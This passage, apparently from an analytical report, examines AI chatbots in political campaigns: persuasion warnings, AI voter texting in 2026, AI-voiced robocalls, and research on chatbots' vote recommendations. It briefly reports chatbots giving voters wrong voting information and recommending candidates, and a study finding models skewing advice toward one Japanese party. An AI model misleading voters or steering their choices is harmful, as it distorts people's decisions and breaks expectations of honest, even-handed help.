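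Warned participants didn't lose interest in the conversation. After the stronger warning they wrote more, and a language model that compared transcripts in pairs judged them more argumentative. Outside a survey, however, they could have avoided the chatbot altogether. The warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their views again. If a warning cut the number of conversations by 20% and the effect of each one by 28%, the total effect would fall by

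1 − 0.80 × 0.72 = 42%

The experiment tested one model, one short conversation and topics on which most academic economists agree. The warning also came immediately before the chat, whereas in a campaign people might have forgotten it by the time they used a chatbot, or heard it dozens of times.

Sending AI messages could also damage a campaign's reputation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in the US and the UK in which people imagined being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. People may react differently to a real message than to an imagined one, but surveys of willing participants don't measure this possible harm at all. If 1% of voters reply to a chatbot and become 10 points more favourable, a loss of about 0.1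 points among the other 99% would cancel the gain.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used such chatbots in 2026. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The texting company Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. Total use is hard to establish because many clients don't want publicity.

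Some campaigns want to listen to voters as much as persuade them. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters so that more people would feel heard. Persuasion would be only a partial measure of such a campaign's success.

The best figures for a single race come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). This response rate of about 0.9% is close to the share of people who sent at least two messages after seeing Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement on Meta.

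Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It also reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be right if the company texted people several times or didn't count every reply as a conversation. The difference matters when estimating the effect on an electorate, because a 10% response rate implies ten times as much exposure as a 1% rate.

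As an illustration, if Taylor's chatbot had persuaded 10% of the people who replied, it would have gained her about 1,000 votes, or 0.09 percentage points among those who received a text. Taylor won easily, but neither her victory nor the number of replies shows whether the chatbot changed any votes.

Texting may be no cheaper than advertising. If each text cost 3 cents, sending 1.1 million would cost $33,000, or $3.30 for each person who replied. This is similar to the cost of a conversation in the Meta trials, although the Wisconsin group could choose to contact undecided voters.

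There is even less evidence on AI calls. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them to skip the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission then made calls with AI-generated voices illegal, as Wisconsin Public Radio notes. Reports of the calls don't estimate how many people stayed home as a result.

### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

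Voters also consult chatbots without a campaign prompting them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that some Americans were using AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the election, described chatbots that gave wrong information about voting and recommended candidates.

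McQue's report also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults. The share who asked about the election was probably smaller, since the question covered information of any kind.

Researchers can find out what chatbots recommend by posing as voters. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles, varying in gender, region and policy views, to five models during Japan's 2026 general election. Stating a policy view changed the probability of a recommendation by as much as 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by no more than 7.

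When a profile included left-leaning views, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the probability that a model would recommend the party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models can access. The party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese news organisations block them. The models' citations are consistent with this explanation, but a stronger test would compare recommendations with and without access to the party's pages.

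The study measured the models' advice and had no human voters. The effect on an election also depends on how many people ask and how many follow the advice. Suppose that 10% of voters ask a chatbot, that it recommends a party they wouldn't otherwise have chosen in 30% of cases, and that 10% of those voters follow the recommendation:

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.3% of voters

Surveys of chatbot use can help with the first number and studies of recommendations with the second. The third requires an experiment on voters.

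### Measuring the effect in a real campaign

Published field experiments don't yet show how AI texting, calling or chat affects votes in a real campaign. Ash and colleagues' study of BallotBot comes fairly close, but it relied on self-reported votes, and its clearest results concerned knowledge. Compared with the voter guide, the chatbot improved the accuracy of answers to in-depth questions by 18% and reduced the time needed by 10%.

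At Wisconsin's response rate, only an enormous campaign could measure its effect on turnout by randomly leaving some voters off its texting list. If a conversation raised turnout by 10 percentage points among people who replied, the average effect across everyone texted would be 0.09 points. Detecting that would take about 4 million people per group, at the 70% turnout assumed earlier. The Wisconsin campaign texted just over a quarter of that number.

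A campaign could get a much better estimate by assigning people to groups after they reply. Half would talk with the persuasive chatbot, and the other half would get a brief, non-persuasive answer. Kalla and Broockman used the same approach in their canvassing experiments. With 10,000 replies, the campaign could detect a difference in turnout of about 2.6 percentage points. This design measures the effect on people who choose to talk, which a paid survey can't do, but it misses any annoyance among people who ignore the text.

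To measure the effect of everyday chatbot use, researchers could encourage a random group of voters to consult a chatbot. If the encouragement raised use from 20% to 40% and support for a candidate by 1 percentage point, the estimated effect on the people it brought in would be

1 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 5 percentage points

An encouragement design assumes that the encouragement affects opinions only by leading people to use the chatbot. Many people don't change their behaviour when encouraged, which makes the average effect smaller, so the design needs far more participants than a survey that pays people to talk to a chatbot.
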